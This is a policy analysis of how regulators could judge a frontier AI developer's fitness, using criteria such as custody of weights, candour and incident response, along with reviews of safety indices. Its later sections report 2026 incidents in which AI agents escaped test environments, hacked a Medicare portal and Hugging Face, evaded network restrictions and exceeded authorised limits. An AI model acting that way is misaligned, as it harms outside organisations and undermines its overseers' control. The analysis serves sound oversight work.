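The finance, nuclear and procurement tests have lasted for decades and share three features. Officials use a written list of factors, though none of the lists is exhaustive. They normally tell a company what the concern is and let it respond. A company judged unfit can later be judged fit, depending on what it does after the first decision.

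The company that ran Three Mile Island was able to regain the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval because the commission specified what had to change. A company can meet a specific demand by replacing a manager or hiring more trainers, but it can do little about a complaint that officials no longer feel comfortable with it.

Requiring a link between past conduct and the licensed activity protects companies from an official's dislikes. An applicant's political donations, for example, would be hard to connect to the safe running of a reactor. But regulators almost everywhere consider candour, with little argument about its relevance. Withholding information helped to end Frensham's career, prompt reporting helps a contractor avoid debarment, and Boeing's silence about MCAS counted heavily against it. This is reasonable because every regulator depends on information it cannot collect itself.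 However, an agency with a weak case can usually find some document that arrived late and use it against the company. A clear list of what a company must report, and by when, would limit the temptation to do so.

None of these procedures stops the government from acting quickly. Before any hearing took place, the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut, and an official can suspend a contractor before hearing its case. The restriction is already in force during the hearing, so the length of the hearing matters a great deal.

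The failures have less in common. The NRC heard so much evidence that it took six years to decide. Under the procurement rules, a proposal alone could do a firm much of the harm of a final decision. The FDA lacked the legal power it needed. The FAA could withdraw its trust but looked too little at the pressure on the people it was trusting. It also could hardly manage without the company it was judging.

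### What does not transfer to AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared Three Mile Island's violations with industry-wide figures, which covered dozens of other reactors. A regulator could not tell whether three security incidents in a year was a poor record for a frontier AI developer, because five or six rivals are too few to establish what is normal, and they all count incidents differently.

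The small number of AI developers also weakens the penalty for being found unfit. Pennsylvania managed without Unit 1 for six years, but the Pentagon might not want to lose one of its main AI suppliers for even six months, and a developer that knows this has less to fear. Its rivals, however, would have good reason to encourage a finding of unfitness, because the excluded developer's customers would be divided among only a few firms.

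Frontier developers have no long safety record either. The FCA can ask about a candidate's earlier employers, and the NRC could draw on years of inspection reports. In January 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy" and noted that leading developers discovered safety problems after releasing their models. Testing has improved since then, but a developer's clean record from those years may mean only that nobody knew how to test for problems. Boeing's history shows that even a long record can mislead, because the old 737's safety was weak evidence about a new system that behaved differently.

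Smith nonetheless argued for licensing, with requirements on security, testing and monitoring at each stage of a model's life. He thought speed might be the most important attribute of any agency running the scheme, and noted that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning. The older regimes are least helpful as a guide to acting quickly. In Frensham's case, the FCA took 21 months to reach a decision after its enforcement team's recommendation. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 and a successor in June.

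A regulator could judge the company once and apply the result to several models, as the FDA hoped to do with software. It would then need to notice when the company changed, because an AI developer can double its staff or lose its head of safety between annual reviews. Temporary suspension orders are harder to adapt to AI. Three Mile Island Unit 1 could still generate as much electricity in 1985 as in 1979, but better models would probably overtake a frontier model during even a six-month suspension. A developer that then won its case would get back a product that few customers still wanted.

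## What criteria would show that an AI developer can be trusted?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and US procurement officials use written lists of criteria to judge whether a company is fit. The US government has published no such list for AI developers, but researchers have drawn up several for other purposes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, identifies nine elements that recur in the safety policies of 12 companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

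A regulator deciding whether to rely on a developer could use the shorter list below, whose six criteria cover most of what matters at release. Each has an indicator that officials can observe, so they don't have to rely on a company's claim to be careful. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Criterion | Definition | Observable indicator | Likely evidence | How a developer could fake it |
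|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | It can find dangerous capabilities before release and limit them | Outsiders repeat its tests and get similar results | Test logs, repeat tests, attempts to break safeguards | Test half-heartedly, or submit a safer version than the one it sells |
| Custody | It protects the weights and knows who can use the model | Its access list matches its account records, and hired intruders fail to steal the weights | Access logs, customer records, security tests | Guard the public product well and leave research servers exposed |
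| Candour | Its disclosures are complete, prompt and accurate | Officials hear of a problem soon after staff find it | Dated internal messages, compared with reports to officials | Keep bad news out of writing, or bury it in a long report |
| Kept commitments | It does what its published policies promise | It keeps specific promises and explains any changes | Old and new policies, release records | Promise very little, or rewrite a promise just before breaking it |
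| Power to stop a release | Safety staff can block a launch that managers want | Staff have delayed launches and kept their jobs | Decision records, interviews, whistleblowers' reports | Stage a token delay, or fill the safety committee with loyalists |
| Response to incidents | It limits the harm, warns those affected and prevents a repeat | It detects and contains problems quickly, and they do not recur | Incident logs, unannounced drills | Label serious incidents as minor |

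### Competence and custody

A company's test results mean little unless its testers tried hard to bring out the worst the model can do. This process, called elicitation, requires giving the model good prompts and tools and switching off its safeguards. METR found commitments to thorough elicitation in seven of the 12 policies. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for describing its methods and gave five companies zero. They also found that no company had committed to a process for discovering dangers outside familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A regulator could therefore ask for some open-ended testing alongside the standard tests.

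The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is useful because the company has to decide what would worry it before it sees the results.

A developer can also pass a rigorous test with an unrepresentative model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies run many versions at once, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-behaved version may describe it accurately and still mislead people about the company. Officials should therefore check that customers will get the version the developer tested, with the same settings.

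Published policies are weak evidence of how well a company protects its model weights. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for security measures because its policy devotes nearly three pages to them and names its encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. But a company's actual security could be better or worse than its policy suggests. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it.

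Officials would have to look inside the company as well as at the service customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may defend its public product well while leaving its training systems exposed. They add that at least two frontier developers have already had research stolen.

None of the Institute's 37 indicators directly covers whether a company knows who has access to a restricted model, the issue that first damaged Anthropic's standing in June 2026. A complete access list would now include any AI agents that can read the model's weights, as well as people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside assessors examine the permissions and security controls of a developer's internal agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks for its staff.

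### Candour and kept commitments

Developers have a reason to hide their failures. According to Avin and colleagues, a company that reports an incident harms its own reputation and cannot be sure its rivals will report theirs. They suggest that developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party until reporting becomes compulsory. That would help the industry learn from accidents, but it would not help a regulator judge a particular company, because nobody could give that company credit for reporting.

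Dates are often the best evidence of whether a company has been candid. If an engineer described a jailbreak in an internal message on Monday and officials heard about it on Friday, the officials can ask what happened in between. A company might respond by keeping awkward discussions out of writing, so officials also have reason to interview staff when there are unusually few written records.

A regulator could also judge a developer by its contracts with outside testers. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 policies and found no promise to let testers report their findings without interference. The regulator could ask to see the contracts and the testers' first drafts.

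Promises are easier to check when they are specific. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the 12 policies. But most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, according to Stelling and colleagues. Several also measure risk by comparison with their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

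California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Regulators can also compare developers' conduct with the White House Accord, which Duball reported on in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

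A regulator should look at how much a company has promised as well as how much it has delivered, so that a developer cannot earn trust by promising nothing. The best existing policies offer a realistic benchmark. A company that adopted the strongest published provision on every criterion would score 54% on the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, three times the median of 18%.

A policy change need not count against a developer, since early promises may turn out to be impractical. But the company should publish what it changed and why. Otherwise outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

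### The power to stop a release, and the response to incidents

Most companies have a written procedure for deciding whether to release a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for it. Far fewer explain who could resist pressure to launch. Eight scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored 10% or less for having anyone who could challenge management's decisions. (Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy before its revision in February 2026.)

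A committee can score well even if executives can overrule it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory body in the same study, but the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. The Institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

A regulator could ask each developer which launches its safety staff have delayed, and then talk to the staff. If there were no delays, every model may have been ready on time, or staff may have been afraid to object. Whistleblowers can help officials find out which explanation is right. The Institute scores a company's written whistleblowing policy separately from its track record, which is sensible because a company can publish a good policy and still punish people who use it.

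How a company is run also affects how much officials can rely on its documents. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to know how staff produced a document and what incentives they had. A reassuring safety report is weaker evidence if its author's bonus depended on the launch date.

Drills can show how a company would respond to an incident. NVIDIA scored 75% for its emergency procedures, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Drills provide better evidence when the staff on duty do not expect them. For example, a regulator could report an invented jailbreak at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the reply.

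Officials would have to define the severity grades themselves, or a developer could improve its record by calling everything minor. Bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to find flaws, offer a partial check on this. A company that receives hundreds of reports and dismisses nearly all of them deserves a closer look.

### Minimum conditions and factors to be weighed

A developer has to meet a minimum condition whatever its other merits. Officials weigh the remaining factors together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A quality should be a minimum condition if its absence could lead to severe harm that the developer's other qualities would not prevent. For a model with dangerous capabilities, four conditions seem to qualify:

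- The developer has tested the version it plans to release for the dangers the regulator has named, and outsiders have reproduced a sample of the results.
- Its protection of the weights matches the harm a thief could do with them, and it can identify everyone who has access.
- It has not knowingly misled the regulator about anything relevant to the release. A company that once did so could recover, as the operator of Three Mile Island did, by replacing the people responsible and changing its procedures.
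- A named person or body outside the commercial teams can stop the release, and the company can quickly restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

Officials could weigh factors such as how early the developer volunteers bad news, how well it keeps its promises, how it has handled incidents and how much testing it does beyond the minimum. These factors could help them decide how many tests to repeat and how many customers may have the model at first. Keeping every published promise should not be a minimum condition, because developers would respond by promising less.

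A regulator can catch a developer violating the condition on honesty, but it can't certify that the developer has never lied. Brundage and colleagues say that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception are not yet feasible.

Open-weight developers could never meet the withdrawal condition, because they do not control every copy of their models. The French company Mistral, which publishes open models, came last in the Institute's index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral told AFP the index did not suit its approach. That is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes such control. But the risk remains, so a regulator that waived the withdrawal condition should ask for stronger evidence of safety before release.

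### Why one overall score hides failures

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI and NVIDIA the same overall score for quite different policies:

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |

xAI did better at describing the dangers, but it committed to much less in the way of safeguards. A regulator that saw only the two totals would not know what to ask either company to fix.

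An average can also favour a developer with one severe weakness. Suppose a developer scores 90 on five of the six criteria and zero on custody, which gives it an average of (5 × 90 + 0) ÷ 6 = 75. A rival that scores 70 on everything would rank lower, with an average of 70, even though the first developer's model is unprotected against theft. Minimum conditions prevent this, because the first developer would fail on custody and officials would never calculate its average.

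The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results could be accurate, since they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, then averages the experts' grades and then the domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so a company can't work out exactly how much any one finding lowered its grade.

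For a release decision, officials should record each criterion separately as "met", "not met" or "not shown", even though overall grades are useful for getting executives' attention and a public ranking may push companies to improve. The "not shown" category matters because the Institute admits that, with mostly public information, it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that four of the nine companies did not complete the Institute's survey. That is a reason to ask them again before concluding that their safeguards are bad.

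### Disputed criteria

**Ownership and foreign ties.** An owner with enough votes can order a company to weaken its safeguards or share its model weights, and a foreign government may be able to force the owner to give that order. Good engineering does not protect against such orders, so a regulator has a legitimate reason to ask who controls a developer.

But nationality is a poor guide to how carefully a company works. The three companies with an F in the Institute's index are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral). G42, based in Abu Dhabi, came third of 12 in Stelling and colleagues' study and was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk. However, the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's policy.

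Claims about foreign ties are also hard to test. The Institute mentions US allegations that leading Chinese firms have military links, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny having them. Officials would do better to treat foreign control as part of custody and ask who could lawfully demand the weights, or who has enough board seats to force the company to hand them over. A small foreign shareholding or an engineer's foreign nationality would then count only if it gave someone access or control.

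**Willingness to serve the military.** A government at war needs suppliers it can depend on. If a developer can forbid certain uses of its model, a commander may lose access to a tool when the army needs it. The Pentagon acted on this kind of concern in March 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Anthropic was resisting use of its models for "all lawful purposes", which would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

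The Institute counts military work under "current harms", and its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". The Pentagon, by contrast, penalised the company for refusing to do more military work.

The Pentagon may reasonably decline to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but that decision is little evidence of whether the public can safely use the developer's next model. Refusing to drop a safeguard under pressure might even be evidence that a company keeps its commitments. A regulator should not count military work for or against a developer, and should consider it only where a military contract creates a separate risk, such as a less restricted version of the model that somebody could steal.

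One criterion is a company's political relations with the government, since officials can supervise a company more easily if it answers their calls and shares what it knows. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls in June, it wrote in its letter that Anthropic had acted "in close coordination" with the government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. Bank regulators also consider cooperation, and it would be odd to ignore it here.

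Officials may start to mistake political agreement for cooperation. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost his job as head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Mint's opinion article *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* argues that when the terms of a deal are secret, the public cannot tell security concerns from favouritism.

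Private assessors' politics can also affect their ratings. One of the Institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could reject that statement and still have excellent safeguards. A regulator should judge a company on specific conduct, such as whether it answered a written request on time, and exclude donations, lawsuits, public criticism and where its staff used to work.

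**Commercial pressure.** A developer that needs a launch to pay its debts has more reason to play down a worrying test result. The Future of Life Institute found that some companies had made their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do, which suggests that commercial pressure affects their policies.

However, all the leading developers compete for customers and investors, so financial pressure alone does little to distinguish them. Revenue also pays for security staff and testing, and a company close to bankruptcy may be more tempted to cut corners than a very profitable one. Officials should therefore treat financial pressure as a reason to look harder, not as misconduct. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest more thorough audits where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. An extra check would be sensible in the weeks before a stock-market listing or a rival's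 big launch.

### Three invented developers

Three fictional companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show how the list would work. Each wants to release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

Alder reported 40 incidents last year and Birch reported none. A regulator that went by the totals would prefer Birch, but the number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported

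Suppose both companies had 50 incidents. Alder detected 80% of them and reported all 40. Birch detected 10% and decided that all five were too minor to report. Birch has a perfect record because it monitors poorly and defines "minor" too broadly.

The regulator doesn't know these figures at first. It samples both companies' logs and stages a mock intrusion at each. Alder notices within an hour and calls officials the same morning. Birch takes nine days to notice. Because of that delay, Birch can't show that it knows who has access to its model, so it fails the custody condition, although the delay doesn't prove that it lied. If Birch had caught the intruder quickly and the regulator had found nothing serious in its logs, officials would have had good reason to believe the zero it reported.

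The regulator gives Alder credit for candour but does not approve it automatically. Six of Alder's 40 reports describe the same fault, an internal agent with permission to copy files from the server that holds the weights. Alder reported the fault promptly each time but never fixed it. The regulator requires Alder to fix it before release, then accepts many of the company's other test results after spot checks.

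Cedar has the strongest safeguards of the three. Officials phone and ask it to withdraw an earlier model within two hours, without explaining why. Cedar refuses, but it replies in writing within 20 minutes, asks for evidence and offers to stop accepting new users while its engineers investigate. It meets all the minimum conditions, and its refusal should count very little against it, because officials gave it no evidence to assess and it still offered a sensible precaution.

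Different facts would change the result. If officials had sent Cedar a working attack and it had declined even to test it, its response to incidents would look poor, however good its safeguards were. If they had asked for a list of everyone with access to the weights and Cedar had refused, it could not meet the custody condition. A demand that Cedar remove its limits on autonomous weapons would have no bearing on whether it was fit to release a model to the public.

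The case is hardest when officials have classified evidence of an attack and cannot share it. Cedar can't judge the danger for itself, so it may not be persuaded, but officials can't safely wait until it is. They could issue a temporary legal order, which Cedar would have to obey. If Cedar complied and challenged the order in court, the challenge should not count against it.

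## What does the record of the leading developers show?

By late 2026 a regulator could draw on several years of promises by AI developers and a few months of serious incidents. This record separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from companies that publish much less about safety. It is weaker evidence about which of the three deserves the most trust, because it comes mostly from documents the companies chose to publish.

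### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers and protect the model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and they ignored press reports and leaks.

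OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one indicator. A regulator should ignore a gap that small, because the two researchers who separately scored every company at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

Some points were also easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't make such products passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

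The scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got zero. But a zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may keep such details private to avoid helping thieves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they do through agreements that let official testers examine their models. Neither got the point for giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

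Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether the commitments changed what companies did. A developer that had always planned to test its models would score as well as one that started testing because it had promised to. This matters for judging integrity, because keeping a promise is better evidence of integrity when the company has to give something up to do it.

The next round of promises was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework.

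It is harder to check whether a company follows its safety framework than whether it has one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that reviewers who grade companies directly against their framework commitments may find compliance difficult to measure and open to interpretation. Stelling and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the commitments written in the frameworks. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

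Anthropic's scores of 80% for the White House commitments and 34% for its framework are compatible. Wang and colleagues often asked whether a company had done something that fitted a loosely worded promise, while Stelling and colleagues judged written policies by the standards of older industries. The quality of a company's framework also doesn't show whether the company follows it.

### The AI Safety Index

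The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence, including news reports, outside tests and companies' answers to a survey. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven experts in AI research and governance graded companies in six areas. "Current harms" covers results on safety tests, real incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Scores use the US school grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is zero.

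| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
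| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The wide gap between the top three developers and the bottom five probably reflects a real difference in their publicly visible safety work. The order of the top three is less certain. Not every expert graded every area, and without the individual grades, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed that Anthropic was ahead or a few generous grades put it there. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because its tests were broader and it used varied outside testers.

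The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the release of Fable 5 six days later or the break-ins described below. The Institute had not published a newer edition by early December. A regulator who consulted the index then would have found a grade for OpenAI based on evidence from before the company's agents attacked another company.

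One of the experts called the section on current harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm" because it relies heavily on standard tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The Institute also admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, which is a serious weakness in any test of honesty.

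The first four companies stay in the same order if the letter grades are averaged without existential safety, which makes up a sixth of the total. Someone who thinks extreme risks from AI are remote might consider that share excessive, and might also object that the Institute campaigns against those risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine developers that have published a whistleblowing policy. But reviewers thought OpenAI's treatment of staff who raised concerns did not match its policy, and they made the same criticism of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. They marked Meta down most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it and for other attempts to suppress dissent.

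### Agents that broke into outside systems

In 2026, developers' AI agents got into the computer systems of organisations that were not involved in their tests. The partial list below shows how quickly the developers noticed and whom they told.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
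| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 20 July | After Hugging Face had already responded | 16 July | Hugging Face |

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. Google's Gemini entered companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to a Ukrainian report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. A regulator would need to know when Anthropic and Google discovered these break-ins and when they warned the affected organisations to judge whether either company was more candid than OpenAI.

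**The Medicare portal.** The dates are best documented for this case, because the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the documents to reconstruct what happened next:

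- It took OpenAI up to 55 days to notice. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past training and test runs.
- Another 29 days or more passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- The public learned of the breach 14 days after that.

The delay in noticing suggests poor monitoring, and the delay in telling the agency raises a question about candour. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to provide a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. This explanation is plausible, but a company hoping to put off an embarrassing conversation could have sent the same email on the same day. The dates support a finding that OpenAI was slow to warn the agency, but only internal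 messages or the people involved could show why.

The way OpenAI gave notice also counts against it. It sent five paragraphs to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read them until the next afternoon. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that Sam Altman had not mentioned the matter when they met earlier in September.

The final two weeks reflect less badly on OpenAI. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without the government's consent. A regulator that measured only the time until public disclosure would blame OpenAI for a delay that was partly the government's doing.

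The seriousness of the breach also matters. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that Services Australia initially rated the impact as low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said he was deeply disappointed by the late notice. He had reason to be, because the agency did not know it had a flaw to repair until OpenAI wrote to it.

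In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that they had already been revoked.

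The behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This admission is strong evidence of weak monitoring because it goes against the company's own interest.

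The 37-page report also counts in OpenAI's favour. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks in which it missed the earlier warnings.

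Both OpenAI cases involved internal agents, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The cases are therefore evidence about how OpenAI runs and monitors its research, but much weaker evidence about the safeguards on the products it sells or how well it protects its model weights.

By 18 September, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If it had counted 12 business days from 12 August, when the Medicare breach was already on file, the public would have known about the breach by 28 August. The deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to check, provided OpenAI also publishes the date each count begins.

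### Weakened promises and voluntary pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, the commitment that had most distinguished its safety policy. Under the new version, it would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend on what competitors were doing.

One reasonable argument for the change is that if rivals would carry on regardless, a pause by one careful company might hand the lead to a less careful one. It is also more honest for a company to admit it would not stop alone than to leave in place a promise it no longer intends to honour. But a pledge to pause is most useful when stopping is expensive and rivals are catching up, and the new conditions release Anthropic from its pledge in those circumstances.

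One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade because it was the most detailed and provided for outside reviews. A regulator could accept both opinions, since the policy gives officials more to check than rival policies do, but they can no longer rely on its strongest promise.

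Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. These changes therefore do little to show which of the four is more trustworthy, but they are a reason for officials not to plan on any of them stopping voluntarily while the others continue. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped.

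OpenAI's conduct over the following months was better than its promises. After the Hugging Face attack, it imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around network restrictions. That month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

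Other developers also held back. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is among the best public evidence that OpenAI can stop a release for safety reasons. It is less clear whether the safety staff could have stopped the release over the executives' objections, since the executives may have agreed with them. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers would be wary of a model that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new restrictions.

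A developer would face a harder test if its staff believed a model was dangerous for a reason outsiders could not see, but customers wanted the model and it behaved well in demonstrations. The developer would lose a great deal by waiting if a rival were about to release something similar and investors expected a launch. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of what it would do then, because it held back after public failures, while governments and the press were watching. Anthropic's earlier decision to limit access to Mythos was less obviously a response to scandal, though its motives are also disputed.

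### Why looking for failures can make a company appear worse

Services Australia had not detected the June breach by the time OpenAI wrote to it. The public knows about the breach only because OpenAI searched its old records, found it and eventually reported it.

Instead, OpenAI faced an Australian investigation and criticism from the prime minister, and the government gained another argument for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. Much of the criticism was about the delay and was fair, but it also gives other developers a reason not to search their old logs. A regulator cannot tell from OpenAI's disclosure how many similar incidents remain unnoticed in other companies' records.

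The AI Safety Index contains a milder example. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI explained how its external tests related to its internal use of a model. It disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Reviewers told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. That was good advice, but the other eight companies may follow the same order or do no such testing at all. A fair comparison would require asking all nine the same question.

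Good judgement can correct for some of this. Reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave and for properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission. They also gave DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai an F for governance, even though no one had reported that any of them retaliated against whistleblowers. One explanation for the lack of reports is that staff had no safe way to complain.

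A count of incidents does not support such a judgement. Knowing who discovered each incident first would be more informative. OpenAI found the Medicare breach before the agency did, but Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did. A developer that usually finds its own failures first probably monitors its systems well, and searching harder can only improve its results on this measure.

Two cases are too few to say which is typical of OpenAI. The measure also depends on victims noticing what happened to them, and Services Australia did not notice.

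## How can a regulator check a developer when the rules are incomplete?

A regulator can check a developer before the company or its victims report a failure. It can test models, audit the company, rely on evaluators who work inside it, examine its argument that a model is safe, listen to its staff, and let it release the model in stages. A good result from one method can't make up for skipping another, because each checks something different.

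| Method | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | What did testers get this version to do? | What it will do in other settings or for more skilled users |
| Company audit | Do the company's practices match its claims? | Anything outside the systems and records that auditors sampled |
| Embedded evaluators | How do staff handle risks from day to day? | Work that evaluators have no time or permission to examine |
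| Safety case | Why does the developer think the model is safe enough? | Dangers that nobody included in the argument |
| Staff reports | What do employees know that the records omit? | Whether a problem is typical, or why staff are silent |
| Staged release | What happens when real users have the model? | What hostile users would do with it |

### Pre-release testing

Testers start with a particular harm, such as an attack on a power company, and use elicitation to see how much the model could help with it. Then they attack the safeguards on the version customers will get. If the results are worrying, the developer makes changes and the testers start again.

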